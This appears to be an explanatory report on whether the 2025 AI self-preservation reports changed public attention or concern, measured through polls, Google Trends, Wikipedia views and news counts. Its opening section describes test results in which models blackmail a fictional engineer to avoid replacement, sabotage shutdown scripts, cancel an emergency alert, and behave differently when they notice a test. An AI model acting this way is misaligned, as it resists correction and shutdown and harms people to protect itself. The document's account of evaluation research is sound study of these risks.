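# Public Attention and Opinion on AI Risk Around the 2025 Self-Preservation Reports

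## What was reported in 2025, and what counts as a public reaction

The self-preservation reports are three publications from May and June 2025 in which researchers described tests where AI models blackmailed a fictional engineer or got around an instruction to shut down. The models were large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies whether people can keep control of advanced AI. Outlets in the United States, Britain and South Korea carried the stories. The many headlines do not by themselves show whether the public became more worried about AI, which is harder to determine.

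In order of publication:

- 22 May 2025: Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, the document in which a developer describes how it tested a new model. In one test the model usually threatened to expose an engineer's affair.
- 24 May 2025: Palisade Research posted a thread on X about OpenAI models that had sabotaged a shutdown script. Palisade Research dates its full write-up, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, 5 July.
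- June 2025: Anthropic published a study of blackmail and other harmful behaviour in 16 models from several companies.

### How the tests worked

All three reports describe situations that researchers built to see what a model would do. In the blackmail test, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at an invented company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for replacing it was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails described the successor as more capable and as sharing the model's values, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of rollouts (complete runs of the scenario). The rate was higher still when the emails implied that the successor had different values.

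That 84% is a share of runs in a scenario that Anthropic designed to leave only two outcomes, blackmail or acceptance. When the model had other ways to argue for its survival, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision, it strongly preferred them. Anthropic judged overall that such extreme actions were rare and hard to elicit, though more common than in earlier models, and that its concerns about the model did not add up to a major new risk. A person who saw only the headline could mistake the 84% for a fact about Claude in everyday use.

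The blackmail passage takes up three paragraphs of a document of about 120 pages, which also contains other alarming findings. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, examined an early version of the model and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived at such high rates. Anthropic largely blamed the model's excessive willingness to follow harmful instructions, which it said it had since mostly corrected. Several of the first news stories reported Apollo's warning alongside the blackmail, so readers who were worried that week may have been reacting to more than the blackmail.

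Palisade's test used very simple maths problems instead of a story with an affair and a villain. The researchers warned each model that the machine might shut down before it finished the problems, and told it to let that happen. According to Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down*, Palisade ran the test 100 times per model. OpenAI's codex-mini sabotaged the shutdown script 12 times, its o3 model 7 times and its o4-mini once, by replacing the script with instructions to skip it. The other models, including versions of Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude, complied every time. With 100 runs each, the difference between 12 and 7 is too small to rank codex-mini and o3. Palisade guessed that the cause was training on maths and coding problems, which may reward a model more for getting round obstacles than for following instructions.

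News coverage obscured some of these details. The Independent's *AI revolt* reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro had also sabotaged shutdowns. This does not match the results from runs with the explicit instruction to allow shutdown, so it presumably refers to runs without one.

Anthropic's June study extended the blackmail test to its competitors' models. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, gave figures for five models and described the 79% rate of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, as the lowest. It was the lowest of those five, but Particle.news' *Anthropic’s Study Finds Most Leading AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail* also lists three models with far lower rates, in versions of the test that Anthropic had adapted.

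| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% | Nolan |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% | Nolan |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% | Particle.news |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% | Nolan |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% | Nolan |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% | Nolan |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 12% (adapted test) | Particle.news |
| o3 | OpenAI | 9% (adapted test) | Particle.news |
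| o4-mini | OpenAI | 1% (adapted test) | Particle.news |

Claude Opus 4 has two headline rates, 84% from May and 96% from June. They come from separate experiments, so the difference does not mean that the model got worse in a month. As in May, the researchers deliberately limited the options, and they wrote that they had forced models to choose between failure and harm. In the most extreme version, a majority of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and leave a company executive to die. Anthropic called that set-up extremely contrived.

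The findings also became outdated quickly. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published the following year, repeated the 96% figure for Opus 4 and reported that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 had blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. However, Anthropic withheld full results for Haiku 4.5, according to the system card quoted by the software developer Willison, because the model so often remarked that it was in a test and because the company did not trust its behaviour there to be representative.

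### When the coverage began

The cutoff date for any before-and-after comparison of the blackmail story is Friday, 23 May. Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025) is time-stamped 7:42 that morning, Eastern time. Fortune's *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (Nolan, 2025) followed at 11:15 and described the test as fictional and highly contrived. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) has the same date. But Axios had already asked Anthropic's executives about the behaviour at the company's developer conference on Thursday, 22 May, so the last clean "before" day is 21 May.

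The shutdown story reached the mainstream press on Sunday, 25 May. *AI Refuses Human Shutdown Command*, an article in South Korea's Asia Business Daily, cites a report published that day by the British newspaper The Telegraph. *OpenAI o3 Model Defies Shutdown Commands and Exposes Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2025), an entry in the AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has the same date. The entry's AI-generated text classifies the result as a hazard, meaning an event that could plausibly lead to harm, rather than an incident, because nobody had been harmed.

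The two stories appeared two days apart. The Independent linked them in a single article, and by 27 May Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, was arguing in Fortune that the public should understand what such results mean. A weekly search count or a monthly poll cannot separate the two stories' effects, so they are better treated as a single event that began on 23 May, in a week that also included Google's developer showcase and other AI news.

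Coverage of the June study had begun by the morning of 23 June, when Nolan's article appeared. This is a weaker dividing line, because part of the finding had been reported about a month earlier. BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, a report on the May launch, quoted Aengus Lynch, a safety researcher who had written on X that blackmail appeared in all the leading models, not just Claude.

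Publicity was part of the purpose of the research, at least for Palisade. Volkov's *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade* describes the group's work as building demonstrations of AI risk for policymakers and the public, and Palisade lists the Wall Street Journal, Fox News and BBC Newshour among the outlets that have featured its research. The number of stories therefore partly reflects how well the researchers presented their work to journalists, not only how much the public wanted to read about it. This doesn't make the results less credible.

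### Attention, awareness, concern and priority

"The public reacted" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them often gets passed off as evidence for another.

Attention is what people or news outlets look at, as measured by searches, page views and story counts. Awareness is whether a person has heard of a given report or event, which is usually measured by asking them. Concern is how worried a person tells pollsters they are about a risk. Priority is how high they rank that risk against other problems, such as prices or crime.

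In a hypothetical office on the Monday after the blackmail story, one man finds the story funny and spends his lunch hour searching for details. His attention and awareness have risen, but his concern hasn't changed. He tells a colleague, who is now aware of the story but never searches for it, so she doesn't appear in the search data. A translator who has lost half her freelance work to software would tell a pollster that AI worries her a great deal, though she has never heard of Claude. The manager says he finds the story disturbing, but he would still tell a pollster that housing is the country's biggest problem, as he did last year.

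The priority people give an issue can also change without any change in their concern about it. If inflation falls and people stop naming it as the main problem, AI may rise in the ranking even though people are no more afraid of AI than before.

The self-preservation reports relate to one fairly specific fear, that people might lose control of AI systems, but many polls ask about AI in general. A respondent who answers "very concerned" may be thinking of jobs, faked videos or a child's homework. A rise in general concern is therefore weaker evidence of a reaction to the reports than a rise in concern about losing control.

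### What it would mean for the reports to have had an effect

The question can now take a precise form: how does concern after the reports compare with what concern would have been, at the same moment, had nobody published them? The effect of the reports is the difference between those two quantities:

effect = concern after the reports − concern at the same date without the reports

The reports' effect on concern about AI can differ from the change in concern between April and July 2025. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50% of adults were very concerned in April and 54% in July. If concern would have reached 53% without the reports, they raised it by one point. They raised it by five points if it would otherwise have fallen to 49%, and lowered it by two if it would have reached 56%. The last case is possible because much of the coverage also described companies testing their models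 for bad behaviour and trying to correct it. Likewise, the reports could have raised or lowered concern even if the polls showed no change.

A pollster can measure the first quantity in the formula, but no improvement in polling will make the second measurable, because it is what people would have thought without the Anthropic and Palisade publications of summer 2025 and the BBC's report of 23 May. People who missed the story are an imperfect substitute, because they differ from those who saw it in other ways. They probably follow the news less, and they may already have had different views about AI.

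Researchers can estimate the missing quantity from observed data. They might extend the earlier trend, assuming it would have continued. They might also check whether a comparison item, meaning a question or search term that the reports should not affect, changed as well. If worry about AI and worry about an unrelated risk rose together, a common cause is the likelier explanation. Or they might run an experiment that shows the story to a random half of a sample. This gives a good estimate of how reading the story affects participants, but a much poorer estimate of how it affected a country. Each method relies on an assumption about the unobserved number, so the estimate will be poor if that assumption is wrong.

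### Reading the polls

Most of the evidence on concern comes from repeated cross-sections, in which a pollster asks a new sample of people the same question at each date. These show only net change. If a tenth of the public grows more worried and another tenth grows less worried, a repeated cross-section can show no change. In a panel survey, pollsters question the same people each time, so they can see how individuals change. But some members drop out between rounds, and repeated questions about AI may lead the rest to notice news about it that they would otherwise have skipped.

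A poll's field dates are the days when the pollster collected answers, which can be weeks before publication. A poll published in June 2025 but fielded in early May cannot show a reaction to the self-preservation reports. Given the coverage described above, a poll counts as "before" if its interviews finished by 21 May, as "after" the first two reports if it began on 26 May or later, and as "after" all three if it began after 23 June. A poll in the field between 22 and 25 May mixes people who could have heard a story with people who could not.

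Finally, samples vary by chance. In a simple random sample of 1,000 people, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level. Real polls have somewhat larger margins because pollsters count some answers more heavily than others to make the sample resemble the population. The design effect is the factor by which this weighting and the sampling method increase the variance. With a design effect of 1.5, the margin grows by the square root of 1.5, to about 3.8 points. The margin for the difference between two such polls is about 5.4 points, so the invented rise from 50% to 54% could be due to chance alone.

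## Search interest: what Google Trends and similar data show

Search records show what people looked up when the blackmail and shutdown stories broke, without relying on their memory as a poll would. These records measure attention rather than concern. The usual source is Google Trends, a free tool that charts the popularity of search terms since 2004 on a scale from 0 to 100. People often mistake these scores for counts of searches.

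### How Google makes the search index

Google produces the search index in roughly these steps:

1. It takes a random sample of searches from the chosen place and period. The sample is about 10% of the total, according to Silk, in *Bondi attacker search data is static, not a conspiracy*, a fact check by the Australian news agency AAP.
2. It removes some of them. Google's FAQ on Trends lists repeated searches by one person within a short time, queries with apostrophes and other special characters, and searches that Google's own AI products make. Terms that very few people search for appear as 0.
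3. It divides the searches for the term by all searches in the same place and period, which gives the term's share.
4. It sets the highest share in the chosen period to 100 and scales the others to match.
5. It adds small random fluctuations, or noise, to protect privacy.

Leaving out the noise, the calculation is:

search index on a date = 100 × (term's share on that date ÷ term's highest share in the period)

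A Google Trends index of 50 means a term had half the share of searches it had at its peak. The index does not show the number of searches.

Google Trends scales every value relative to the chart's peak, so one large spike can hide a real rise elsewhere on the chart. As a hypothetical example, suppose Google's sample contains 500 million searches every week.

| Week (invented data) | Searches for the term | Share per million | Index, May to July chart | Index, May to September chart |
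|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | 1,000 | 2 | 50 | 2 |
| Mid-June | 2,000 | 4 | 100 | 4 |
| Late August | 50,000 | 100 | not on the chart | 100 |

Search interest doubled between May and June on both charts. The line climbs from the middle to the top of the chart with the shorter time range, but moves only two points on the longer one, where most readers would call it flat. Adding a far more popular second term also flattens the line, because Google scales all the terms on a chart to a single peak.

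The index can also rise without any increase in searches for the term. If total searches fell from 500 million to 400 million in a holiday week while searches for the term stayed at 1,000, the term's share would grow from 2 to 2.5 per million, a gain of 25%.

Google Trends charts can also mislead when a search term is rare. After an attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, social media users shared charts that seemed to show people abroad searching for an attacker's name beforehand. Jacques Raubenheimer, a biostatistician at the University of Sydney, told Silk that scaling magnifies the noise when search volumes are near zero. Google said that such spikes may not reflect any searches. Charts also change between downloads because Google keeps drawing new samples. Startup Daily's *How misinterpreting Google Trends data led to Bondi conspiracy theories* (2025), by a researcher who has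 studied the tool, recommends combining many samples, which takes time because Google adds only one new sample a day for charts covering longer periods.

Results also depend on the wording of the search. A search term on Trends covers every query that contains its words, so "AI risk" includes searches for "AI risk assessment template". Google also offers "topics", which group spellings, translations and related words under one heading. *Google Trends Data*, a methodological note from the OECD's AI observatory, explains that the observatory uses topics for this reason. But its charts cover broad subjects such as machine learning and robotics, so they would not show a reaction to a story about blackmail.

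### The plateau of June and July 2025

The search data for these weeks contain one known anomaly. An online forum user pointed out that the search index for "AI risk" and "AI safety" had jumped on Thursday, 5 June 2025. It stayed high for eight weeks, until Friday, 1 August, and dropped back to its earlier slow growth the next day.

The timing does not support crediting the self-preservation reports for the jump in the index. Axios and others had published the blackmail story by 23 May, 13 days before the jump, and the shutdown story followed two days after the blackmail story. The index had already been high for more than two weeks when Fortune (2025) joined the second round of blackmail coverage on 23 June.

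The shape is also wrong for a news story, since interest in one normally peaks and then fades. Some evidence comes from Trending Now, a Google page that lists searches surging above Google's forecast. Urman, Hannák and Baumann (2026), in *GoogleTrendArchive*, saved that page every day for over a year and found that the median surge lasted 3.3 hours and the longest 47.8. Those figures leave out any slower interest that may follow a surge, and the team had to estimate when about 15% of surges ended. Even so, two months at a steady height would be very unusual for a news story. A run of separate stories might keep interest up for that long, but it would produce a series of bumps, and it would not explain why people stopped searching on the same night.

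**The EU consultation.** The rise probably did not come from the European Commission's request for comments on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, though this has been suggested. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened a consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* gives the dates as 6 June to 18 July, so the consultation opened a day after the jump and closed two weeks before the drop. The law firm Steptoe describes a questionnaire about practical examples of AI systems and responsibilities along the AI value chain. Such specialist topics are unlikely to have drawn wide public interest.

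The Commission's consultation on "high-risk AI systems" may still explain some of the rise in searches for "AI risk". Trends counts queries that contain a term's words in any order, so it would have counted lawyers looking up the consultation, and a small number of them could noticeably raise the figure for a rarely searched term. But they would have had less reason to search for "AI safety", which rose on the same day.

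**Automated queries** could explain this pattern, because a program can start on one day, run at a constant rate and stop on another. In the invented example above, about one search a minute would be enough to double the index, since 1,000 extra searches in a 10% sample correspond to about 10,000 a week overall.

Google tries to remove automated searches from Trends but does not catch or exclude all of them. In April 2026 Google still warned in its FAQ that it may keep some as a security measure, because removing them would show the senders that Google had identified them. By July 2026 it had changed the wording to say that it filters out the vast majority and that irregular activity gets through only "in very rare cases". The change could reflect better filtering or just public relations.

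The volume of automated searching is large. On 19 December 2025 Google sued SerpApi, which collects and sells Google's search results. In *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping*, Google's general counsel, DeLaine Prado (2025), accused the company of getting round security measures. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Sued SerpApi Over Scraping Search Results* (2025) quotes Google's estimate that SerpApi sent hundreds of millions of artificial requests a day, up by as much as 25,000% in two years. That estimate comes from the plaintiff, and according to the software company Silktide the case has since ended in dismissal. If Google counted even a fraction of those requests in Trends, they could outnumber genuine searches for a rare term.

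Chatbots are one possible source of the searches. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Using SerpApi To Scrape Google Search Results* (2025) relays a report that OpenAI was using SerpApi's data to answer some questions about current events. A person who asked ChatGPT about AI risk might have triggered a Google search without knowing it. However, people kept using ChatGPT after 1 August, so this explains a rise better than it explains the sudden end.

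Chris Camillo, an investor who was betting against Google's stock, also noticed strange spikes in Trends. In the summer of 2025 he cited them on X as evidence that AI-generated queries were inflating Google's search figures. Jonathan Snow of the marketing agency Avenue Z replied on 20 August that Trends shows normalised data rather than raw counts, that Google filters out spam, and that the agency's clients would have seen conversion rates fall if fake visitors had been clicking on their advertisements. Snow disclosed that he owned Google stock, so both men had a financial interest in the answer. His rebuttal is fairly convincing on advertising revenue, which was Camillo's main target. It is much weaker on Trends, because a program that searches for "AI safety" and never clicks on an advertisement would not show up in any client's accounts.

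The search marketing agency Assertive Media later raised a similar suspicion about the term "seo" (search engine optimisation), whose Google Trends index rose sharply in 2025 and 2026 after twenty years of gradual change. The agency suspects that the rise comes from Google's AI Mode, which breaks a user's question into many smaller searches. Google says it excludes these searches from Trends, and Assertive Media has no direct evidence that they are counted. The index for "seo" also kept rising, whereas those for "AI risk" and "AI safety" came back down.

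A closer precedent is from 2019, when a rise that probably did not come from ordinary users lasted for weeks in Google Trends. A participant in a Google question-and-answer session said that daily searches for "loans" had risen from seven or eight thousand to around four million, and that the spike was visible in Trends in many countries, including Germany, where people do not normally search for the English word. The numbers were still in the millions a month later. Google's John Mueller replied that a team was looking into it but gave no cause, Search Engine Roundtable reported.

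A change in how Google samples or scales searches could also produce a sudden step. TickerTrends, which sells search data to investors, describes such a fault in *Correcting the Signal*. In mid-October, unrelated keywords, from consumer brands to new technologies, surged together with the same shape and timing. This fault came too late to explain a rise in June, but it shows that such errors can happen. A smaller problem on 12 August, reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Trends Stalled With Four Hour Filter* (2025), affected only a list of very recent trends and also came after the plateau had ended. The noise that Google deliberately adds is an unlikely cause because it produces isolated spikes, not 58 high days in a row.

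No one has established what caused the plateau. Its abrupt start and end suggest that a person or company switched something on and later off, perhaps a script, a campaign or a setting at Google. Growing public worry about AI would not easily explain them. Until the cause is known, the plateau should not count as evidence that the self-preservation reports drew attention, let alone that they raised concern.

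### How comparison terms could narrow it down

A researcher could rule out several of these explanations in an afternoon by downloading data for other search terms over the same weeks. Terms such as "food safety" or "flood risk" share a word with the two odd terms but have nothing to do with AI. If they also jumped on 5 June and dropped on 2 August, the problem is in Google's data. The table lists other patterns to look for.

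| Pattern between 5 June and 1 August | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| "Food safety" and "flood risk" make the same step | A change in Google's sampling or scaling |
| Only the AI terms rise, with no dip at weekends | Automated queries |
| "AI risk" rises mainly in EU countries, and "AI safety" much less | The EU consultation |
| "AI blackmail" and "Claude" peak on 23 May and again in late June, then fade | News coverage of the reports |

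Weekend data can help distinguish human searches from automated ones, because people look up work-related subjects less then, while scripts keep running. The researcher would need to repeat the downloads on several days and average them. It would also help to include a common term such as "weather", which Google recommends for judging scale.

Comparing many search terms is difficult on the public Google Trends website, which allows no more than five at a time and rescales them with every request. On 24 July, Google (2025) announced a data service that keeps the same scale across requests, so researchers can combine and compare results for dozens of terms. It still gives relative interest, not absolute counts, and was initially open to a limited number of testers. The service covers the past 1,800 days, so June 2025 will stay within range until the spring of 2030.

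### Searches for extinction, suicide and regulation

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) charted worldwide searches from August 2021 to September 2025 to see whether warnings about AI had caught on. Their paper, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, contains the best-documented series for this period. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk and thinks that talking about human extinction is a bad way to do it.

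The first chart shows search interest in "AI extinction" alone. Interest peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a statement that AI might cause human extinction. An international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England that November had little effect on searches. A smaller peak followed in August 2025. The captions mention no peak in May or June 2025.

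The second chart adds "AI suicide", which has three peaks matching news coverage of the deaths of a man in Belgium (April 2023), a 14-year-old in Florida (October 2024) and a 16-year-old in California, Adam Raine (August 2025). The last peak matters by far the most to the paper's argument. A third chart adds "AI regulation", which stays near zero until the Raine story and then rises with it. The paper's text dates the rise to late August and a caption to mid-August, but either date is well after the self-preservation reports and the end of the plateau. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a concrete, personal harm made people look up regulation when years of warnings about extinction had not.

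They may be right, but the charts exaggerate the contrast. The peak for "AI suicide" sets the scale for the other terms, just as the late August spike does in the invented table above. "Near zero" means small relative to that peak, and searches for "AI regulation" could have doubled in June without a visible change. The rise in "AI extinction" in the same weeks is also odd, because a story about a teenager's death gives readers little reason to search for human extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues treat the rise as a side effect of the suicide story. Readers may have moved from one AI danger to another, but a data fault could also cause several rare terms to jump at once, and the paper includes no comparison item to distinguish the two explanations.

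For the self-preservation reports, the first chart is the most informative because its scale isn't set by a spike in searches after a suicide story. If the reports had prompted a number of searches for "AI extinction" comparable to that of May 2023, the chart should have a second large peak, but the captions describe none. This is weak evidence against a large surge of interest in extinction. It is a poor measure of interest in the reports themselves, because a reader who had just learned that Claude blackmailed an engineer would probably search for "Claude blackmail".

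### Searches for the blackmail story itself

"Claude blackmail" and "AI blackmail" would be much better search terms to track than "AI risk". Hardly anyone had a reason to search for them before 22 May, so almost any rise would have come from the story. Nobody appears to have published a search series for either term. Raubenheimer's warning that a flat line at zero followed by a sudden spike is "probably not to be trusted" would apply to such a series, but it matters less when the date of the event is known in advance. A spike that began on 23 May in repeated samples, and in several countries, would be hard to explain as noise. Trends uses Coordinated Universal Time for charts of 30 days or more, so an evening search in New York counts toward the next day.

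Urman and colleagues' archive of Google's Trending Now is another source of search data. Google keeps only seven days of this data, but the archive runs from 28 November 2024 to 3 January 2026 and covers 125 countries. About 14 days are missing, mostly in September 2025, so coverage of May to July 2025 is good. For each surge in searches, the archive records the start and end, the location, the approximate number of searches and the related queries that Google grouped together.

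A researcher could use this archive to check whether the blackmail story trended on 23 May, in which countries, and for how many hours. The shutdown story might appear as a separate surge two days later, which weekly search counts would not show. The researcher should search the grouped queries as well as the headings, since "claude blackmail" could be listed under "anthropic". The archive would also show whether "AI safety" surged on 5 June.

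If a story about a safety test is missing from the archive, any burst of searching for it was small. The archive holds about 175,000 surges for the United States, or roughly 450 a day, and its volume categories start at just 100 searches. It includes AI products: "chatgpt" trended in all 125 countries, and "deepseek" in 117. Most of the largest trends concern sport or weather, so a story about a safety test is unlikely to rank near the top. Slow, steady interest would not appear, because Google flags only sudden departures from its forecast.

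South Korea needs separate treatment because Google is less popular there than the local search engine, Naver. South Korean newspapers covered the shutdown story, but few Google searches for it would be weak evidence of low public interest without Naver's own trend data, which Urman and colleagues recommend adding.

### Wikipedia page views

Wikipedia page views avoid some of these difficulties. The Wikimedia Foundation publishes each article's daily views as absolute counts, so a spike in August does not make a rise in May look smaller. Suitable articles would include those on Claude, AI safety and existential risk from AI. As with the blackmail searches, no one seems to have published before-and-after figures for them.

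Pew Research Center reports that bots produced more than 88 billion Wikipedia page views in 2025, and that human views were running about 8% below the previous year's level. Wikimedia blames the decline on chatbots and on AI summaries in search results. A count of page views should therefore exclude bots as far as possible and allow for the general decline. For example, an article that kept its 1,000 daily views, when an 8% decline would have left it with 920, was doing almost 9% better than expected. Some people who wanted to know more about the blackmail story may have asked a chatbot instead, and they would appear in neither Google's nor Wikipedia's figures.

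## News coverage: how much there was and how it is counted

Unlike searches and page views, which measure readers' attention, counts of news stories measure editors' attention. Many outlets covered the blackmail and shutdown tests in May and June 2025, but it is hard to say how many because the total depends on which outlets a researcher includes, which words she searches for and how she counts copies of the same article.

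### Outlets and search words

The largest study of these months, *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues, 2025), comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the European Parliament. It used a Commission system that collects articles from more than 25,000 websites worldwide, and it separately analysed about 2,000 sites that experts regard as frequent sources of false information. Other reports in the same series usually draw on about 500 mainstream outlets in the EU, according to the European Science-Media Hub's *Science media intelligence reports*, so differences in totals across the series would mostly reflect which outlets were included.

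The search string, or the words that qualify an article for the count, matters even more. Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues searched for phrases such as "generative AI" and "large language model" in more than 30 languages, but only in the headline and roughly the first 300 characters of the text. Their English list omits "AI" on its own, "chatbot", "Anthropic" and "Claude". The search was wider in Greek and Latvian because those lists include the ordinary words for artificial intelligence. This may be why one of the main topics for May 2023 is Greece's use of AI to find undeclared swimming pools.

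Headlines about the blackmail test varied a lot. HuffPost's *Amazon-Backed AI Model Would Try To Blackmail Engineers* (2025) includes neither Anthropic's name nor the model's. IBTimes UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test* includes the model's name but not the word "blackmail". The table compares these with four other headlines.

| Outlet | "Anthropic" | "Claude" | "Blackmail" | "Generative AI" |
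|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Semafor | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Fortune (Nolan) | Yes | No | No | No |
| IBTimes UK | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| HuffPost | No | No | Yes | No |
| BBC | No | No | Yes | No |

A headline search for both "Anthropic" and "blackmail" finds two of the six articles. A search for either word finds all six, but also many reports of ordinary blackmail trials. A search for the Joint Research Centre's phrases finds none of the six. Those phrases are also absent from the opening lines of the articles by Axios, Nolan, HuffPost and IBTimes UK, so the study's 293,729 articles probably don't include these four.

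Searching the full text works better, since all four of those articles have "Anthropic" and "blackmail" near the top. But a full-text search also picks up a long profile of Anthropic's chief executive that mentions the test once, in passing. The researcher then has to decide how prominent a mention must be for an article to count.

### Copies, events and shares

News agencies sell their articles to other outlets, many of which publish them unchanged. In an invented example, 40 outlets each write their own story about an AI test. A week later, ten outlets write their own stories about another test, and 190 websites reprint a single agency article about it. The number of web pages has risen from 40 to 200, but the number of different texts has fallen from 40 to 11. Page counts are better for estimating how many places a reader might have seen the story, and text counts for estimating how many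 newsrooms chose to report it themselves.

Even one outlet can produce duplicates. Nolan's article about the engineer's affair exists at three web addresses. Fortune (2025) dates one copy 24 May, a day later than the others, so a program that counts addresses would find three stories over two days.

For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 921,057 links to AI articles from GDELT, a project that monitors online news worldwide. To exclude aggregators and press-release sites, they kept only links to outlets on a curated list, which left 178,172. Some of the discarded 81% must have been real journalism from outlets not on the list, but without this step the count would have been about five times as high.

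Counting events instead of articles removes the copies but creates other difficulties. The OECD's incident monitor, which classed the shutdown result as a hazard, works as follows according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*:

1. Event Registry, a news-tracking service, groups articles about the same happening into an event.
2. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models are OpenAI's, so they help decide whether a story about OpenAI's models counts.
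3. Another model checks whether a new event matches an existing entry.
4. The monitor adds further articles to an entry for four days. Later articles are likely to end up in a separate entry.

The self-preservation reports appear in at least two OECD entries. In the entry dated 25 May, the OECD's software combined Palisade's shutdown test with o3's unrelated discovery of a security flaw in Linux. *AI Models Defy Shutdown* (OECD, 2025), dated 27 May, covers the shutdown test again, along with the blackmail. A monthly total of events would therefore rise by about two, however many newspapers ran the story.

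Ground News, a site that groups articles and rates the political leanings of their sources, also split the blackmail story into separate groups. One group has seven articles, and 75% of its sources lean left. Another, *Anthropic’s New AI Model Blackmails Engineers to Avoid Deactivation*, has half of its sources leaning right and includes a general roundup of that week's developer conferences. A person who looked at only one group would misjudge both the amount of coverage and its politics.

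A researcher must also choose between a raw count of stories and a share of coverage. The OECD observes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The share fell because AI news as a whole grew faster. As with the search index, a busy week for AI news would lower the blackmail story's share even if the number of articles about it stayed the same. Using a share of all news would avoid this problem, but a war or an election would affect that share.

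### AI coverage in the middle of 2025

Two more datasets cover the months of the reports. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* is a preprint about a year of news headlines. CARMA, a company that measures media attention for communications professionals, studied 2025 coverage in *Hype, hope or harm?*

| Dataset | Period | Sample | Category closest to loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues | January 2022 to July 2025 | 293,729 mainstream articles | "Security and defence", one of 14 frames |
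| *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* | August 2024 to July 2025 | 20,581 headlines | None among its five themes |
| CARMA | January to December 2025 | 12,000 articles from 500 outlets in 37 markets | "AI is out of control", one of 16 narratives |
| OECD monitor | Updated daily | Events, each with one or more articles | "Hazard", which covers any plausible future harm |

Overall AI coverage was past its peak when the reports appeared. Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues found that mainstream coverage of generative AI peaked in January 2024 and had nearly halved by March 2025, two months before the blackmail story. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* found the most headlines in October 2024 and January 2025, and a gradual decline by the middle of 2025. Neither study's summary lists May or June 2025 as a peak.

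This does not mean the reports got little coverage. The Joint Research Centre's total averages about 6,800 articles a month. If the search had caught a hundred articles about blackmail, they would have made up 1.5% of an average month, and an ordinary dip in product news could have offset them.

Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues used software to sort the articles into clusters of similar content. In May 2025 the main clusters included generative AI's effect on employment and strategy changes at Google and Apple. In June they included job cuts at Amazon and a lawsuit by Disney and Universal against the image generator Midjourney. In July they included Netflix's first use of generative AI in a series. None concerns blackmail or shutdown, although five articles are enough to form a cluster.

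The Joint Research Centre's study cannot show how much coverage the reports received, because its search string probably missed most of the articles. The published list of clusters is also only a selection, and GPT-4o's labels for them are often too vague to exclude anything. A cluster called "The Rise and Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence" could contain almost any article about AI. The 14 frames do not help either, because none of them separates an AI system that resists its operators from, say, a data breach or an armed drone.

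The headline study cannot show it either. Its themes are broad, such as healthcare and business, education and governance, and investment. Any headlines about blackmail would most likely fall under "AI Future and Societal Change", along with many other topics. The researchers rated 18.3% of headlines as positive and 5.1% as negative, so the tone of AI news that year was mostly neutral and more often positive than negative. That average could still include a few weeks of alarming coverage.

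### Anthropic's share of the coverage

The figures in CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* are about companies and people, so they are more relevant to a story about Anthropic. In 2025, OpenAI had 22% of company-level AI coverage and Anthropic had 4%. ChatGPT featured in 36% of all coverage and Claude in 4%. Among AI leaders, OpenAI's Sam Altman had 33% of the attention and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had 4%.

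If Claude appeared in 4% of 12,000 articles, that is about 480 in a year, or 40 a month. This count includes every kind of news about the model, so the blackmail story can account for only some of it. So although the story was reported worldwide, it did not make Anthropic a leading subject of AI news in 2025.

An annual average can hide a busy month. If the total number of articles were the same each month, a company with 3% of coverage in eleven months and 15% in the twelfth would average 4% for the year. CARMA's annual figure therefore doesn't show whether there was a large spike in May.

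CARMA analysed 12,000 articles over twelve months, and Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, used 6,006 articles over six months for the follow-up. Both come to almost exactly 1,000 articles a month, or two per outlet, which suggests that CARMA draws a sample of fixed size instead of collecting every article. Such a sample can show what AI coverage consisted of, but not whether the amount increased.

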